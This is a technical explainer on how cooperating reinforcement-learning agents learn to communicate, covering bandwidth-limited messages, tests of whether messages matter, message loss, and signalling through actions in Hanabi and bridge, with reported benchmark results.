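1. The sender's network produces a number x, and the sender adds a random number ε between −δ/2 and δ/2, where δ is the width of the rounding steps.
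2. The sender rounds the result to the nearest step and sends the number of that step, which is an integer.
3. The receiver converts the integer back and subtracts the same ε, which it knows because both agents generate it from a shared seed.

For example, let δ = 1, x = 2.3 and ε = 0.4. The sender rounds 2.7 to 3 and sends 3, and the receiver subtracts 0.4 and gets 2.6. The error of 0.3 is as random as ε and doesn't depend on x. During training, the channel therefore only adds noise to x, and gradients can pass through it as they do in DIAL. Unlike in DIAL, which rounds only after training, the agents train with the integers they will later send.

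Small integers take fewer bits to send than large ones, so the training objective penalises each number x by log₂(2|x|/δ + 1). With δ = 1, the penalty is 0 for x = 0 and about 2.5 bits for x = 2.3. Agents can lower it by using numbers near zero for what they report most often.

Kapoor and colleagues tested this with a speaker that saw a goal on an 8 × 8 grid and a listener that had to walk to it. The goal was always one of six squares, and the listener always reached it. The speaker used 0.25 bits on average for the most common goal, which came up 51.5% of the time, and about 16 bits for the rarest, which came up 0.3% of the time.

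Messages averaged 4.75 bits, while the theoretical minimum for these frequencies is 1.81 bits. A fixed code that numbered the six goals would need only 3 bits. The paper attributes the extra length partly to the rarest goal coming up in only 52 training episodes, too few to learn a short message for it, and partly to the penalty depending on the size of x instead of directly on how often a message occurs.

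Adding the method to existing algorithms cut the number of bits sent by a factor of roughly ten or more compared with 32-bit messages. Changes in success rate were mostly within chance variation, but TarMAC's success rate fell by about 6% on the hard traffic junction. On a hard pursuit task, a team using a plain Transformer, the general-purpose architecture behind language models, sent about 7,600 times fewer bits but succeeded about 10% less often.

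On the hard traffic junction, the same kind of team cut the bits it sent by a factor of about 180,000 with no loss in performance. Kapoor and colleagues take the plain Transformer's strong results as a sign that specialised communication architectures may be unnecessary. But the team may never have needed its messages, since it could drop nearly all of them without doing worse.

### One code for several tasks

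*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) introduces Multi-task Communication Skills (MCS), which trains one message-generation module for all agents in all tasks instead of learning a separate code for each task. Observations differ in length from task to task, so MCS represents each one as a list of entities, such as teammates and enemies, with the same features for each. A Transformer turns this list into a message of ten numbers, whatever the task. During training, a second network learns to predict the senders' actions from their messages, which encourages agents to share what they are about to do. MCS drops this network after training.

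Zhu and colleagues compared MCS with methods that also learn several tasks at once but send no messages. The table shows the average win rates and, in the last column, the better of the two methods without messages:

| Group of tasks | MCS | Best method without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting items in a grid, two agents | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Collecting items in a grid, three agents | 0.99 | 0.83 |
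| StarCraft battles with Marines | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| StarCraft battles with Stalkers and Zealots | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Football | 0.79 | 0.66 |

MCS did clearly better in three of the five groups. However, its network design also differs from that of the other methods, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from messages. Zhu and colleagues tested MCS without its prediction network and without the step that drops unimportant messages, but not without messages. The StarCraft results are especially hard to interpret because teams without a channel can win many of its battles, which is why Kapoor and colleagues left StarCraft out of their tests.

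### Testing whether messages matter

Agents can send messages that look meaningful but that no other agent uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two requirements for communication: positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening, where the messages change what the receiver does. Most measures used at the time tested only for signalling.

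To show why this is a problem, they trained two agents on games in which both saw randomly drawn payoff tables, exchanged messages and then acted. Each agent had its own payoffs, so the games were not pure team tasks. One agent's messages clearly predicted its next action. Speaker consistency, the usual measure of this, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its action, meaning how much the message reduces uncertainty about the action. It was 0.20 in games with two actions per player.

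Lowe and colleagues then replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training. The senders' speaker consistency was still 0.20, although the receivers could not have learned anything from the messages. It was 0.17 even when the part of the network that produces messages was not trained. It fell to 0.03 only when a separate network produced the messages. In the original design, actions and messages came from the same inner layers. These layers learn to sort situations by the best action, so almost any message computed from them will correlate with the action.

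They also changed the messages of fully trained agents to see whether the receivers would act differently. The change had practically no effect in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The agents had little reason to listen, because they could predict each other's actions about as well from the payoff tables as from the messages. The experiment shows that correlation is poor evidence that learned messages are useful, but it doesn't show that they are usually useless.

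A higher reward with the channel than without it is better evidence that the messages are useful. This comparison requires training two teams from scratch, one with messages and one without. Cutting the channel of a trained team is easier but can mislead. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so the reward may drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. Agents may also solve a task without using their language. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, reports that agents with large enough networks did this by memorising their environment.

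When a team in the two-door game uses its messages, robot 2 often goes left after robot 1 sends "left". This alone does not prove that robot 2 uses the message, because in shared rounds both robots have read the same sign. Changing the message is a better test, but it affects robot 2 only when robot 2 has not read the sign, which happens in a quarter of all rounds. In the other rounds, the test cannot distinguish a robot that communicates perfectly from one that ignores its partner.

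The messages are worth 3.125 per round, the difference between the average of 9.375 with messages and the 6.25 that a team trained without them can reach. Cutting the channel after training overstates their value if each robot treats the silence as "nothing seen". The robots then go only when they have read the sign themselves, and the average falls to 4.375, which puts the value of the messages at 5 per round.

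## How much must agents say, and what if messages are lost?

The robots in the two-door game earn 9.375 on average if each reports what it saw in every round, but they can earn the same with fewer messages. If a robot sends nothing when it saw nothing, its partner can treat silence as "nothing seen". The robots then send 75% of the messages they could send, a share researchers call the communication rate. If they can also tell shared rounds from private ones, they can stay silent in shared rounds, where both have read the sign, and the communication rate falls to 25%.

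Half of the remaining messages change nothing because the partner has also read the sign. But the sender can't tell when this is so, and cutting more messages lowers the reward. If only robot 1 may send, the message rate falls to 12.5% and the average reward to 8.75. The robots average 7.5 without a channel, so robot 1's messages add 1.25, and robot 2's add only another 0.625.

Real channels have limited bandwidth, so a team needs some way to find out which messages are worth sending.

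### Gates

The simplest way to send less is a gate, a part of the network that decides at each step whether an agent sends anything. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added one to CommNet, the network in which each agent receives the average of its teammates' hidden states. In their version, IC3Net, agent j receives

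cⱼ = C × (1/(J − 1)) × Σ gₖ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

where hₖ is agent k's hidden state, C is a learned matrix and the gate gₖ is 0 or 1. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so training treats it like an action and makes it more likely if a high reward follows. IC3Net also trains each agent on its own reward instead of the team's average.

Singh and colleagues tested the gate in a game where predators search a grid for a prey that doesn't move. The prey, also an agent, earned a reward for every step before a predator found it. It learned to stay silent, since its messages would have given away its position. When predators had to share the reward for reaching the prey, they sent messages while searching and stopped once they had arrived. When their reward rose with the number that arrived, they kept their gates open nearly all the time.

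The cooperative result makes sense, since a team with one shared reward has no reason to close the gate when messages carry no penalty. Singh and colleagues therefore fixed the gate open for the traffic junction. At medium difficulty, IC3Net cars that saw only their own position succeeded in 89.3% of runs, compared with 54.3% for CommNet. This gain came from the individual rewards, not the gate.

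A cooperative team learns to send less only if messages reduce its reward. Suppose each message in the two-door game reduces the team's reward by 3. If both robots send in private rounds, the average reward is 9.375 − 0.5 × 3 = 7.875. If only robot 1 sends, it is 8.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 8, so robot 2 should stay silent. *When to Communicate* (2026) also objects that IC3Net's gate learns from reward alone, without an explicit measure of how uncertain the agents are or how far their beliefs differ. The paper's own gate uses the divergence between beliefs.

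### Limits on information

A gate sends all of a message or none of it, while other methods limit how much information each message contains. The usual measure is entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode a message. In a private round, a robot's report is "nothing seen" half the time and "left" or "right" a quarter of the time each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits.

*Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (2019) proves that limited bandwidth restricts the entropy of messages. Its method, IMAC, trains agents with an information bottleneck, a penalty that makes the network compress what it passes on and keep only what helps with the task.

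Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, combined such a limit with a term that rewards useful content. Their method, NDQ, extends QMIX. Agent i can send a different message Mᵢⱼ to each teammate j, and training maximises

Σ [ I(Aⱼ; Mᵢⱼ | Tⱼ, M₋ᵢⱼ) − β H(Mᵢⱼ) ], summed over all receivers j

Here I is the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action Aⱼ, given the receiver's own history Tⱼ and the messages from everyone else. H is the entropy of the message, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises it. Each number in a message is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Training pushes the means of useless numbers towards zero, so the agents can leave out numbers whose mean is below a threshold.

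In one example task, three sensors sit in a row. Target 1 is always in area 1, and sensors 1 and 2 earn 20 if both scan it. Target 2 appears in area 2 half the time, and sensors 2 and 3 earn 30 if both scan it. Each scan costs 5. The best plan is to scan area 2 when target 2 is there (30 − 10 = 20) and area 1 when it isn't (20 − 10 = 10), which averages 15. But sensor 1 can't see area 2. QMIX, whose agents send no messages, reached 12.5, the average if sensor 1 always scans and wastes 5 whenever target 2 appears.

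With β = 0.001, NDQ learned the smallest sufficient code, in which sensor 3 sends sensor 1 a single number showing whether target 2 is there. With β = 1 the agents stopped sending anything, and with β = 0.00001 sensors 2 and 3 both sent sensor 1 the same information. The method therefore depends on a good choice of β, which varies from task to task. Wang and colleagues used 0.00001 for StarCraft.

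The StarCraft tests of NDQ cut the units' sight range from 9 to 2. On one map, a flying scout has found four enemies, and two fighters that start elsewhere have to learn where the enemies are. NDQ teams could drop more than 80% of their messages without a significant fall in win rate, but their win rates fell sharply when they dropped all of them.

Messages can also be cut short when bandwidth varies. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) points out that IMAC produces all the numbers in a message at once, in no particular order, so the important ones may not arrive. The paper's method generates the numbers one after another and trains the team to act on incomplete messages, so that the beginning of a message is useful by itself.

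### Who talks to whom

A team of 20 agents has 20 × 19 = 380 possible sender–receiver pairs at each step. Many methods treat the agents as nodes in a graph and these pairs as its edges, and remove the edges that aren't needed. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024) introduced CommFormer, which learns the graph and the agents' networks together. CommFormer performed about as well as methods in which every agent shares its information with all the others. A follow-up, *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024), added a gate that lets each agent decide when to receive messages, and performance stayed about the same in most scenarios.

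*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) compares twelve methods that process messages along such a graph. Half of them use a proxy, a central node that collects every agent's message, builds the graph and sends each agent a result. If the agents still need the proxy after training, each must have a perfect connection to it, which is realistic in a warehouse but not for a fleet of drones. Two of these methods avoid this requirement by using the proxy only in training.

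In the other half, agents exchange messages with teammates in range. Repeating the exchange spreads information further, because each agent passes on what it has just received. After two rounds, an agent has information from its neighbours' neighbours, but the team has sent twice as many messages. A method called LSC reduces the number of messages by having nearby agents elect leaders. If 20 agents have four leaders and each of the other 16 contacts one leader, they need 16 messages to the leaders, 12 between the leaders and 16 back. That is 44 messages, compared with 380 if every agent messaged every other.

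### Pruning messages after training

The methods above train agents to cooperate and to send fewer messages at the same time. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MUTE* that these two aims interfere with each other. When they trained teams on the scout map, win rates fell as the communication rate fell. They also object to using mutual information to measure how useful a message is, because a misleading message that makes the receiver choose a bad action has high mutual information with that action even though it harms the team.

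MUTE starts with a team that has learned to play with unlimited communication, then estimates what each message is worth and removes the cheap ones. The worth of agent i's message is its counterfactual message value:

ΔQᵢ = Q\*(τ, a) − Q\*(τ, ã), with ã = (aᵢ, ã₋ᵢ)

Here τ is the agents' histories, a is the joint action they choose with all messages, and Q\* is the trained team's estimate of future reward. In ã, the sender keeps the same action and the teammates choose again without message mᵢ. The formula resembles COMA's, which compares an agent's action with the alternatives.

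Suppose robot 1 has read "left" in a private round and tells robot 2. If robot 2 has also read the sign, it goes left with or without the message, so ΔQ = 0. If it hasn't, it would wait without the message, so ΔQ = 10 − (−10) = 20. The 20 overstates the channel's value, as cutting the channel of a trained team does, because robots that had never had a channel would have waited and earned 5.

Computing ΔQ for every message at every step is slow, so MUTE trains a second network that takes all the messages and estimates all their values in one pass. The pruning phase then minimises

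Σ ‖m‖₁ + β Σ (Qᵢ\* − Qᵢ)²

The first sum pushes the numbers in a message towards zero only if the message's estimated value is below average. The second sum, called behavioural anchoring, penalises differences between each agent's action values Qᵢ and the original team's values Qᵢ\*.

When two messages duplicate each other, anchoring also preserves one of them. If two robots read the sign and a third missed it, either message alone would be enough for the third robot. Each message therefore has a counterfactual value of zero, and a simple rule that deletes zero-value messages would delete both. But deleting both changes the third robot's action values and raises the anchoring penalty, so the total loss is lowest when exactly one message is kept.

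Zuo and colleagues trained every method for four million steps. The table shows MUTE's results on seven of their ten tasks. In Hallway, the agents start at different distances from a goal and win only if they all reach it at the same moment. For the last two columns, the experimenters discarded a growing share of the messages. Each number in those columns is the area under the curve of win rate against the share discarded, which is roughly the average win rate over all levels of loss.

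| Task | MUTE's win rate | Communication rate | Area under loss, MUTE | Area under loss, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, four agents | 100% | 3% | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Hallway, two groups | 100% | 10% | 0.157 | 0.018 |
| Traffic junction, hard | 65% | 5% | 0.564 | 0.464 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 86% | 2% | 0.808 | 0.191 |
| StarCraft, Corridor | 73% | 1% | 0.302 | 0.074 |
| StarCraft, scout and two fighters | 81% | 23% | 0.498 | 0.402 |
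| SMACv2, ten Zerg units | 55% | 3% | 0.319 | 0.178 |

On several maps, including MMM2 and Corridor, the performance of teams trained with full communication collapsed once more than 20–30% of their messages were missing. MUTE still won about 90% of battles on MMM2 when nearly 80% were missing. The comparison favours MUTE, since its agents had trained with few messages and the others had not. MUTE also hardly needs to communicate on MMM2, where its area under loss is close to its normal win rate. On Hallway with two groups, by contrast, MUTE sends only 10% of the messages but fails without them.

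Anchoring and the choice of which messages to prune both matter. Without anchoring, the win rate on MMM2 fell from about 95% to below 30% when pruning began. On a map with a scout and ten exploding units, pruning random messages instead of low-value ones reduced the win rate to about 50%, compared with about 80% for MUTE.

Zuo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much pruning can reduce reward. The limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a typical discount factor γ of 0.99, so the experiments are better evidence of a small reduction than the proof is.

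### Letting the receiver ask

In the methods so far, the sender decides what to send, although the receiver knows better what it is missing. Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, let the receiver request a single entry from a teammate's observation. The method needs observations that form a table of groups and entities, such as the subnets of a computer network and the machines in each. At each step:

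1. The receiver turns its own observation, and a record of which entries it can't see, into a query vector.
2. It picks the group that best matches the query, and then the teammate most likely to know about that group.
3. It sends that teammate the query and the group.
4. The teammate picks the best-matching entity that it can see in the group and returns its address and its features, exactly as observed.

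Choosing in stages reduces the number of outputs needed. In one test, six agents attack a simulated company network with nine subnets of up to 16 machines each. A single choice among all combinations would need 9 × 5 × 16 = 720 outputs, whereas three separate choices need only 9 + 5 + 16 = 30.

Zhao and colleagues compared HiComm with two methods that send learned vectors, CACOM and T2MAC. They also trained teams with no messages, which set the floor, and teams in which every agent received all its teammates' observations, which set the ceiling. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the kilobytes that each agent received per episode:

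| Method | Network attack, IPPO | Network attack, MAPPO | SMACv2 Terran, MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages (floor) | 1,436 (0) | 990 (0) | 13.6 (0) |
| CACOM | 1,517 (41.3) | 1,692 (36.8) | 14.7 (37.0) |
| T2MAC | 1,623 (143.8) | 1,554 (134.2) | 14.4 (155.8) |
| HiComm | 1,527 (8.4) | 1,941 (7.7) | 15.6 (6.8) |
| Full view (ceiling) | 1,763 (8,420.6) | 2,110 (8,420.6) | 16.4 (187.6) |

In the network attack, HiComm closed about 85% of the gap between floor and ceiling with MAPPO but only 28% with IPPO, where T2MAC did better. HiComm had the highest reward of the three methods in the other nine comparisons, and closed 62–73% of the gap in the SMACv2 battles. The largest saving that Zhao and colleagues report is in the last column, where T2MAC sent 23 times as much data as HiComm, and CACOM sent about five times as much.

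Requests save data when the answer is longer than the question. In the two-door game they would save little, since "which door?" is as long as "left".

### Lost and late messages

All the results so far, apart from MUTE's tests with discarded messages, assume that every message arrives. Real robots often lose contact for a while. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* cites field tests in which robots without a line of sight stored data until a connection returned. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues conclude that graph-based methods don't yet fully account for noise and lost messages.

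The two-door game shows what a loss costs. Suppose that a robot sends a message only when it has read the sign, and that the channel loses each message with probability e. The receiver can't tell a lost message from one that its partner never sent. Losses matter only when exactly one robot has read the sign, which happens in a quarter of all rounds. In those rounds, a loss turns +10 into −10, because one robot goes and the other waits. The average is therefore

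9.375 − ¼ × 20 × e = 9.375 − 5e

The silent policy, with which robots that can tell the kinds of round apart earn 7.5, is better once e exceeds 0.375.

One of the robots' two options is to send every message twice, which lowers the loss rate from e to e² if losses are independent. At e = 0.375, the average rises from 7.5 to about 8.67. Repeating messages never makes the robots certain, as in the coordinated attack problem, and it helps less if losses come in bursts.

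Alternatively, the robots can change what silence means. If a robot that has read nothing and received nothing goes left instead of waiting, a lost message does less harm, because left is the correct direction half the time. But the robots no longer earn a sure 5 when neither has read the sign. This rule earns 8.75 − 2.5e, which is better than the original rule once e exceeds 0.25 and better than the silent policy until e reaches 0.5. Because the original rule earns more when no messages are lost, a team that trains only on a perfect channel has no reason to learn this one.

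Training with losses is also the standard remedy for neural networks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) tested it on small movement tasks, with messages that got lost depending on the distance between agents. These are the average rewards in a pursuit game:

| Training | No loss | Heavy loss |
|---|---|---|
| All messages arrive | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| 20% of messages dropped at random | 70.3 | 68.7 |
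| The same, plus a bonus for using messages that arrive and a penalty for depending on lost ones | 134.7 | 138.0 |
| No messages | 5.2 | 71.2 |

Dropping a fifth of the messages in training reduced performance only slightly on a perfect channel and prevented the collapse. The paper's own method, which uses the bonus and penalty, did best in both columns. However, the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages (89.9 for the average of 134.7). The bottom row is also hard to explain, since the quality of the channel shouldn't affect a team that sends nothing. The collapse in the top row is consistent with the MUTE experiments, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

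In two other tasks, the paper's method did better when trained with the same message loss as in the test than with the general 20% loss. In one of them, under moderate distance-based loss, the average reward was −98.0 with matched training and −127.6 without. A designer who can measure the real channel should therefore simulate it in training.

Late messages need a different remedy, because an agent can wait for them. The same paper describes DACOM, in which agents learn how long to wait for each other's messages, and TMC, in which agents store received messages to make up for lost ones. An old message helps if the situation changes slowly, but in the two-door game a message that arrives after the robots have moved is useless.

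### When messages don't help

Teams that can't exchange messages sometimes do as well as teams that can. On Corridor, where six units hold a narrow passage against 24, MAPPO, which has no channel, won 77% of battles, and MUTE, which has one, won 73%. Zuo and colleagues point out that MAPPO needed all four million steps to get there and was winning only 42% after two million, by which point MUTE had finished its main training. But both methods used the same total budget, and MUTE's result varied so much between runs that a four-point difference means little.

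On SMACv2 the channel seems to matter even less. In battles between ten-unit Terran teams, other methods overtook MUTE by the end of training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, which tests how agents handle random units and positions more than how they coordinate. Their results with a doubled pruning threshold are more direct evidence, because MUTE's agents then sent no messages on three maps. The win rate fell from 55% to 54% with ten Zerg units and from 57% to 48% with ten Terran units. On the map with a scout and ten exploding units it fell from 74% to 39%, so there the team needed the 8% of messages it normally sent.

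Messages can even make agents perform worse. In a StarCraft task from Singh and colleagues, ten units had to find one enemy unit on a large map. Agents trained on the same average reward succeeded in 9.2% of runs with CommNet and 18.0% without messages. The CommNet agents tended to gather and search together, which covers less ground.

Language models that work together show the same mixed pattern. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, studied pairs in which a larger model sees a task's whole context and sends a short message to a smaller one, which sees only part of it and must take the next step. These models didn't learn a code together through a shared reward, since both already know English. The table shows how often the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose both the right target and the right action:

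| Benchmark | Without a message | With a message |
|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 77.5% |
| RepoBench (working with code repositories) | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 88.9% | 65.3% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 75.0% |

Xie and colleagues describe the value of a message as the receiver's gain minus a "protocol tax", the extra errors from reading and interpreting it. On BFCL the receiver was nearly always right by itself, so it had little to gain. The tax also depends on the models. Messages from a sender the same size as the receiver did less harm on BFCL (91.0%) and helped slightly on ToolSandbox (91.7%). Messages from gpt-5.4 to gpt-4o-mini raised accuracy on ToolSandbox from 80.3% to 100%.

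An agent can also receive the right information and still take the wrong action. Xie and colleagues gave eight receivers the same messages on ContextBench. GLM-5 identified the right target in 74.1% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 73.2%, but GLM-5 got both the target and the action right in only 38.2%, compared with 73.1% for DeepSeek-R1. GLM-5 often chose to read a file when it should have edited it.

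A rule that decides at each step whether to send a message can save many tokens. On 300 steps from ContextBench, the smaller model was right 65.0% of the time without messages, using 1,300 tokens per step, and 78.7% of the time when it always received one, using 3,235. A selector that estimated the benefit and drawbacks of a message in advance reached 73.7% with 1,735 tokens. It works like IC3Net's gate, except that here silence has a clear benefit, because every message uses tokens and some mislead the receiver.

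## How can an action carry information to a teammate?

Suppose the robots in the two-door game can't send messages, but robot 1 moves first and robot 2 can watch. Robot 1 goes to the open door if it has read the sign and waits if it hasn't, and robot 2 copies it. In shared rounds both robots reach the open door and earn 10. In private rounds they earn 10 if robot 1 has read the sign and 5 if it hasn't, which averages 7.5. Over all rounds they average 8.75, the same as when only robot 1 could send messages.

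Copying earns less than the 9.375 that free messages earn because robot 2 can't use what it alone has read. In an eighth of all rounds, robot 2 knows which door is open but has to wait because robot 1 is waiting, and the team earns 5 instead of 10. Copying also makes robot 2 move a step later. Suppose this delay multiplies the reward by γ. Robots that can tell the two kinds of round apart earn 7.5 by moving at the same moment, so copying is better for them only if γ is above 0.86.

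### What an action does and why the agent chose it

When robot 1 goes left, the only direct effect is that it now stands at the left door. Robot 2 learns which door is open from robot 1's choice to go there. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the difference between what happened and why. In its example, a driver behind a row of stopped cars can't see past them, but infers from the other drivers' decision to stop that a pedestrian is crossing.

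To learn from a choice, an observer has to know how the other agent chooses. Let x be what the acting agent has seen, P(x) the observer's probability for it, and π(a | x) the actor's policy. After seeing action a, the observer should believe

P(x | a) = π(a | x) P(x) / Σ π(a | x′) P(x′), summed over everything x′ that the actor may have seen

This is Bayes' rule. If the policy gives a the same probability whatever the actor has seen, the action leaves the observer's belief unchanged.

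Suppose robot 2 has read nothing and sees robot 1 go left. What this tells robot 2 depends on robot 1's policy:

| Robot 1's policy | Probability that the left door is open |
|---|---|
| Go to the door it read, wait if it read nothing | 1 |
| Go to the door it read, go left if it read nothing | 2/3 |
| Move at random | 1/2 |

Under the middle policy, robot 1 always goes left when the left door is open. When the right door is open, it goes left half the time, because it has read nothing. So if robot 1 goes left, the odds are two to one that the left door is open.

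### Hanabi

Much of the research on signalling through actions uses the card game Hanabi, in which two to five players work as a team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold five cards each, or four if there are four or five players. They see every hand except their own. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and each player in turn does one of three things:

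- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which recovers one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Give a hint, which uses up a token. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it.

Completing a stack also recovers a token. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but gets 0 if it loses all three lives. If the deck runs out, each player has one more turn.

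Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal the colour and rank of each of the 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points to one card and says "red", the hint does not reveal the card's rank, but the card is probably playable because the teammate chose to use a token on it. They also observe that even beginners play such cards with confidence in their first game.

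In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured this effect in recorded games. For every card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. For example, if the hints leave eight possible cards and three of them are playable, the literal failure probability is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed. With a fair shuffle and players who use only what happens in the game, the gap tends to zero if the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content.

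In games between people on an online platform, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. The cards they played failed 5.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% if they had always played the safest card based on literal content alone. The platform's community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably have a smaller gap. Pairs of simple rule-based programs had a gap of −0.6 points, mainly because most of the cards they played were already certain to succeed.

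The gap also depended on how a partner chose its hints. With each of three programs, people played cards with similar literal failure probabilities, between 38% and 41%. Their plays failed 34.4% of the time with a program that didn't reason about intent when choosing hints, and 14.4% of the time with one that did.

### Rewarding informative actions

One way to get agents to signal is to reward them for it. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, do this with an algorithm called policy-belief learning. Each agent has two networks. The belief module takes the public history, including the partner's actions, and estimates what the partner privately knows. The policy module takes this estimate and the agent's own observations and chooses an action. Training adds a bonus to the team's reward R:

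R + α [KL(x ‖ b\*) − KL(x ‖ b′)]

Here x is what the acting agent privately knows, b′ is the partner's belief about x after the action, b\* is the partner's best belief so far, and α sets the size of the bonus. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a belief is from the truth. Since x is a definite fact, the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the probability of x under that belief.

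Suppose robot 1 has read "left" in a private round. Before robot 1 moves, robot 2, which has read nothing, gives this a probability of 1/4. If robot 1's move raises that probability to 1, the bonus is α times log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An action that only restores a belief damaged by an earlier action earns no bonus, because the new belief is compared with the best belief so far.

The meaning of an action depends on the sender's policy, and the bonus depends on how the partner interprets the action. The algorithm therefore trains the policy and the belief module in turn. It plays many games with the current policy and trains the belief module to predict the hidden information in them. Then it holds the belief module fixed while it improves the policy, and repeats both steps.

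Tian and colleagues tested this on the bidding phase of bridge, with opponents who always pass. Two partners each hold 13 cards and take turns to propose a contract, which sets how many tricks they have to win and which suit, if any, is trumps. Each bid must be higher than the last. Bids are also the partners' only way to tell each other about their cards. The table shows what some of the learned opening bids meant, in high card points (4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack):

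| Opening bid | Average points held in the named suit | Partner's estimate | Average points held in all suits | Partner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | – | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| One spade | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| One club | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| Four clubs | 6.6 | 6.2 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| Three no trumps | – | – | 18.3 | 18.5 |

On 30,000 test deals, the full method scored higher than versions without the bonus, without a belief module, or with a belief module trained only once. The bonus slowed learning at first, and agents that ignored their partners were ahead for roughly the first 400 training iterations. Agents that remembered only the latest bid did worse than those that remembered every bid. These comparisons show that each part of the method helps, but not that it bids better than other programs. An earlier program, penetrative Q-learning, got strong results with the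 help of a hand-written rule for choosing the final contract. Tian and colleagues left such aids out.

The bonus also worked when the agents had separate belief modules. In a game called Silent Guide, one agent sees which of three landmarks is the goal, and the team's reward depends on how close the other agent gets to it. The guide can't read its partner's belief module, so it uses its own module to estimate the partner's belief. With the bonus, the guide learned to go to the goal, and its partner learned to follow. Without the bonus, the partner learned to ignore the guide and went to a point between the three landmarks.

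### Keeping a public belief

The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), which Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applies Bayes' rule explicitly. It is based on the coordinator described in an earlier section, which gives each agent a prescription, a rule that names an action for everything the agent may privately see. All agents keep the same public belief, which gives the probabilities of the hidden cards given only what everyone knows. On each turn:

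1. Every agent runs the same network on the public belief and the visible state of the game, which gives a probability for each prescription.
2. Every agent draws the same prescription, using a random seed that they all share.
3. The player whose turn it is applies the prescription to the cards it sees and takes the action.
4. Every agent rules out all hidden cards for which the prescription would have named a different action.

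Agents have to try out new behaviour to learn, but teammates learn nothing from a random action. BAD resolves this conflict by randomly choosing the rule that determines the action. Everyone knows which rule it chose, so the action remains informative. Bard and colleagues point out another problem with trying out single actions. A signal's meaning depends on all the situations in which the sender would use it, so changing the signal in just one of them gives a misleading estimate of the new signal's value.

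The agents can't calculate the exact public belief in Hanabi, because a two-player game can start with 6.2 × 10¹³ different pairs of hands. BAD therefore stores separate probabilities for each card position, as if the cards were independent. After an action, it draws sample hands from this belief (3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final test) and checks which of them would have led to the action. Suppose a position holds the red 1 in 300 of the samples, and 240 of these would have led to the action. BAD then multiplies the likelihood of a red 1 in that position by 0.8. The cards aren't independent, since the only red 5 can't be in two positions at once. BAD partly corrects for this by subtracting the copies of each card that are probably in other positions from the number still available.

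BAD averaged 24.174 points in two-player Hanabi when teams kept their points after losing all their lives, and 23.917 under the official rules. With the more generous scoring, a recurrent network that received card probabilities based only on hints and card counts averaged 23.919, so the explicit belief added about a quarter of a point. BAD played perfect games 58.6% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the recurrent network.

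The agents developed conventions unrelated to the literal content of their hints. A hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played that card next in more than 80% of cases. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the agents conveyed roughly 40% of their information through such conventions.

### How exploration blurs a signal

Most learning algorithms explore by sometimes taking a random action instead of the greedy one, the one with the highest estimated value. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how this weakens the signal. If an agent explores with probability ε and has |U| actions, its policy is

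π(a | x) = (1 − ε) × [1 if a is the greedy action for x, otherwise 0] + ε/|U|

The last term is the same for every x, so it adds a share of the observer's old belief back into the new one.

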